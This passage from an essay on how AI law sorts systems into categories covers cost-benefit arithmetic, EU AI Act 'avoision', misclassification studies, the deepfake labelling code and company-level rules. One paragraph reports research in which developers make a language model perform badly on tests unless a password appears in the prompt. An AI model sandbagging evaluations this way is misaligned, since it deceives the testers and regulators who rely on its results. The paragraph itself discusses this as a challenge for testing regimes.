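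Companies might keep paying for sorting beyond that point. An exemption saves a company 4, and 99 activities in 100 qualify for one, so a company that doesn't know its category would pay up to 3.96 to find out. But society gains only 3 from each exemption, because the exempt activity still causes a harm of 1. If sorting cost 3.50, companies would pay for it even though it would leave society worse off. So their willingness to hire lawyers to argue about a category is poor evidence that the category is useful.

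Mistakes also reduce the benefit. Each dangerous activity that passes as harmless costs 496, which is the harm of 500 minus the 4 saved on the duty. With free sorting, as before, the split has to identify at least five of the ten dangerous activities to beat the undivided duty. When sorting costs something, it has to be more accurate:

| Sorting cost per activity | Net benefit if all ten are identified | Fewest of the ten it must identify to beat the undivided duty |
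|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,960 | 5 |
| 1 | 3,960 | 7 |
| 2 | 2,960 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 2,460 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,960 | Not possible |

The table assumes that no mild activity ends up in the dangerous group by mistake. Each such mistake would waste only 3, so missing one dangerous activity is about as bad as burdening 165 mild ones. A sensible rule would therefore apply the duty in doubtful cases.

A regulator could also use a rough proxy first and carefully sort only the activities it picks out. In the earlier example, the proxy picked out 100 activities, eight of them dangerous. If the proxy is free and careful sorting costs 2.5 per activity, sorting only those 100 gives a net benefit of 3,718, compared with 2,460 from sorting all 1,000. But applying the duty to all 100 without sorting them gives 3,692, so careful sorting adds only 26.

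### Changing the label instead of the product

The EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to change how they describe a product. Making a system comply can cost up to €400,000, according to an estimate cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), while fines for breaking the law can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. A company may therefore do best by obeying the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, which Yew and colleagues call "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion.

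A company can try to avoid the Act's duties in three ways. It can try to escape the Act altogether, for example by having a person pass on an AI's advice so that the product no longer seems autonomous. It can claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Japan similarly used a research exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Or the company can accept that the Act applies but move its product into a category with lighter duties.

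Suppose a company builds software that marks school essays. If it sells the software as a marking tool, the software is high-risk, because the Act's list includes education. The company could instead release a general-purpose model and mention schools as one of its many uses. The Act imposes fewer duties for general-purpose models, even those that pose a systemic risk, than for high-risk systems. Teachers could then give the model the same essays with the same instructions, and their pupils would get the same marks.

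The company might even pass its duties on to the school. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose can become its provider. If the company's documents never mentioned marking, it could argue that the school had changed the purpose. If that argument succeeded, the school would have to test and document software it didn't build. The argument would be weaker if the company had advertised the product to schools as a way to save time on marking.

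Yew and colleagues describe what companies could do and acknowledge that there is little documentation of it happening, partly because the law is so new. They point out that some companies call their AI general-purpose while also offering it for education. That would fit the strategy, but "general-purpose" also accurately describes most chatbots.

Splitting a category gives companies more boundaries to exploit, but a law with a single category still has an outer boundary, which the first type of avoidance targets. The more a company saves by crossing a boundary, the stronger its incentive to cross it, so one category with heavy duties could tempt more companies to leave than several categories whose duties rise in small steps. Paz suggests that regulators simulate how companies would respond before adopting a rule, which could help them find the boundaries most profitable to cross.

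Companies can also manipulate safety tests. Yew and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a language model perform badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. They compare this to the software that Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during testing. A law that sorts models by test results would therefore need testers who can examine how a company prepared its model, which would make sorting more expensive.

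### Honest mistakes

Companies can also put a system in the wrong category by accident. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer and colleagues built an online questionnaire that leads users through the AI Act's risk tiers, and tried it on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own projects, such as a chatbot for cybersecurity questions or software to detect fights in video from trains, while at least two researchers watched. The other 67 used the questionnaire alone.

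The researchers saw several people misunderstand a term and choose the wrong category. Some didn't know whether their software counted as an "AI system". Others struggled with "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define differently, so experience with one law could mislead them about the other. When asked about banned practices, several people thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of how it was meant to be used. Of the observed employees who later answered a question about their confidence, only half said they had felt confident using the questionnaire on their own.

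Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 (31 percent) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the one that asks whether any of 20 other EU laws requires an independent body to check the product. The employees had definitions and worked examples, so people with only the text of the Act would probably find it harder. But the team collected its data before February 2025, when the European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system.

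A difficult classification can still be correct, and Schnitzer and colleagues don't report how many were wrong. In the invented example, if sorting is free and companies misplace the same share of mild and dangerous activities, the split has a higher net benefit than the undivided duty as long as that share is below about 37 percent. At 50 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin, the net benefit falls to 995. Kaplow similarly argues that if courts assign cases to categories largely at random, the effect is much the same as if the law had never made the distinction.

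In 1983, Diver proposed an experiment to measure the error rate. Researchers would ask a sample of people to apply a rule to the same invented cases. The share of answers that agreed with one another would measure the rule's transparency, the share that matched its author's intent would measure its congruence, and the time people took would measure its accessibility. A regulator could run this test with a few dozen companies while a law is still in draft.

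The Act has only four tiers, so the number of categories had little to do with the employees' difficulties. The hardest question required knowledge of 20 other laws. A split by output channel might be easier for them, because an engineer usually knows whether a system sends its output to a reader or to another program. It would help less with unfinished systems or those with many functions, which employees also found hard to classify.

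### "AI-assisted" and "fully AI-generated"

The EU has also tried a finer distinction and then dropped it. Article 50 of the AI Act requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI was involved. In December 2025, independent experts working with the European Commission drafted a voluntary code on how to do this. Diritto Bancario's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025) reproduces the draft, which asked publishers to use two categories. "Fully AI-generated" covered content that an AI had produced without authentic human material, such as a video made from a written prompt, and "AI-assisted" covered mixtures of human and AI work.

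The second category was very broad, with examples ranging from replacing someone's face to summarising a human-written text. It also included removing noise if that made an interview seem to take place somewhere else, so an editor who used AI to remove traffic noise would have had to decide whether the change misled viewers about the location. At two minutes a clip, an editor with 200 clips a day would spend almost seven hours on such decisions.

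The two categories also reflected how much of the content AI had made, which is a poor guide to how misleading the content is. A real video of a politician with a few words replaced could mislead voters more than an entirely generated video that looks slightly wrong. The draft would have given the first video the milder-sounding label, "AI-assisted".

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced that the distinction had been "completely removed". It gave no specific reason, but said the new draft as a whole was more flexible and less burdensome. The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) comments that the two categories would have meant "a significant ongoing classification burden" for publishers. The new draft focused on where to put the label in each kind of media, which is much easier to check.

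The distinction came back in the final code, published on 10 June, but only as an option. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), publishers can use one of three EU icons (one for fully generated content, one for modified content and a basic one that doesn't distinguish between them) or design an equivalent label of their own. In tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons significantly better when they included a word such as "modified". That is a reason to offer more specific labels, but it doesn't show that viewers were less likely to believe a false video.

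If a publisher had trained its staff in January to use the two categories, the training would have become unnecessary in March and partly useful again in June. These changes probably caused little disruption, because the code is voluntary and the duty to label such content didn't begin until August. A law that changed its categories after companies had built products around them would cause far more. Even the optional icons require some judgement. According to PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained*, the icon for fully generated content is for material without human editorial control apart from prompting. A designer who generates twenty images, picks one and crops it may wonder whether that counts as control.

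### Rules for whole companies

If sorting takes so much work, lawmakers could use even broader categories instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying rules for the most powerful AI to the companies that develop it, rather than to particular models or uses. Such a rule could depend on how much a company spends on AI research. It would avoid the dispute about how much training compute makes a model a "frontier model", and it could cover a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, even if no one had "deployed" the model.

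The benefit depends on how many of the dangerous activities those companies carry out. Suppose that a few large companies carry out 200 of the 1,000 activities, including eight of the dangerous ten. A duty on all 200 removes 4,192 in harm and costs 800, for a net benefit of 3,392. Sorting every activity individually would have a higher net benefit only if it cost less than about 1.57 per activity, instead of 2.97. If the large companies carried out only five of the dangerous activities, however, the net benefit would be 1,895, slightly less than that of a duty on everyone.

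A company-level rule therefore misses the dangerous activities of small companies and burdens the harmless activities of large ones. A large developer would have the same duties for its invoice sorter as for its hacking tests unless somebody distinguished between them. In practice, the company would do that in its safety framework. Diver thinks the rules an agency writes for its own staff can be less precise than those for the public, because the staff share training and have supervisors. An AI company's employees also share training and have supervisors, but those supervisors may want to release the product. An outside inspector would have to check how the company had sorted its activities, so sorting would still take work.

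### A general duty of care

Lawmakers could also replace categories with a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Diver's rule against pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" is of this kind. A company can't escape a duty of care by avoiding listed sectors or staying below a compute threshold. Legislators with different views can also agree on it more easily, because they don't have to decide exactly what it forbids.

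Coarse categories leave it to officials and courts to decide which cases qualify. Kaplow gives the example of a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. Legislators can list the substances in advance, or they can ban "hazardous" ones and let a court decide after a release which substances qualify. With the second approach, a company may not know what the law requires until someone has been harmed. This is a serious drawback for rare disasters, because there will be few court decisions to learn from and each may follow a catastrophe.

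A general duty isn't necessarily more sensitive to individual cases either. A court can in theory consider everything, but Kaplow points out that courts have limited time and money, and that many detailed codes take more circumstances into account than a jury would. Diver adds that vague wording is easy to misinterpret. A company whose activity is one of the dangerous ten could sincerely believe that its precautions are reasonable, and a cautious company might give up something harmless for fear of a lawsuit.

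Official guidance can make a duty of care more predictable, but it does so by bringing categories back. Kaplow argues that if everyone expects courts to rely on a government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost as if it contained the study's results. An agency could revise such guidance faster than legislators could amend a law, which would be useful for compute thresholds that soon go out of date. But the agency could also change an important category boundary with less public debate, and a company that had followed the guidance might still lose in court.
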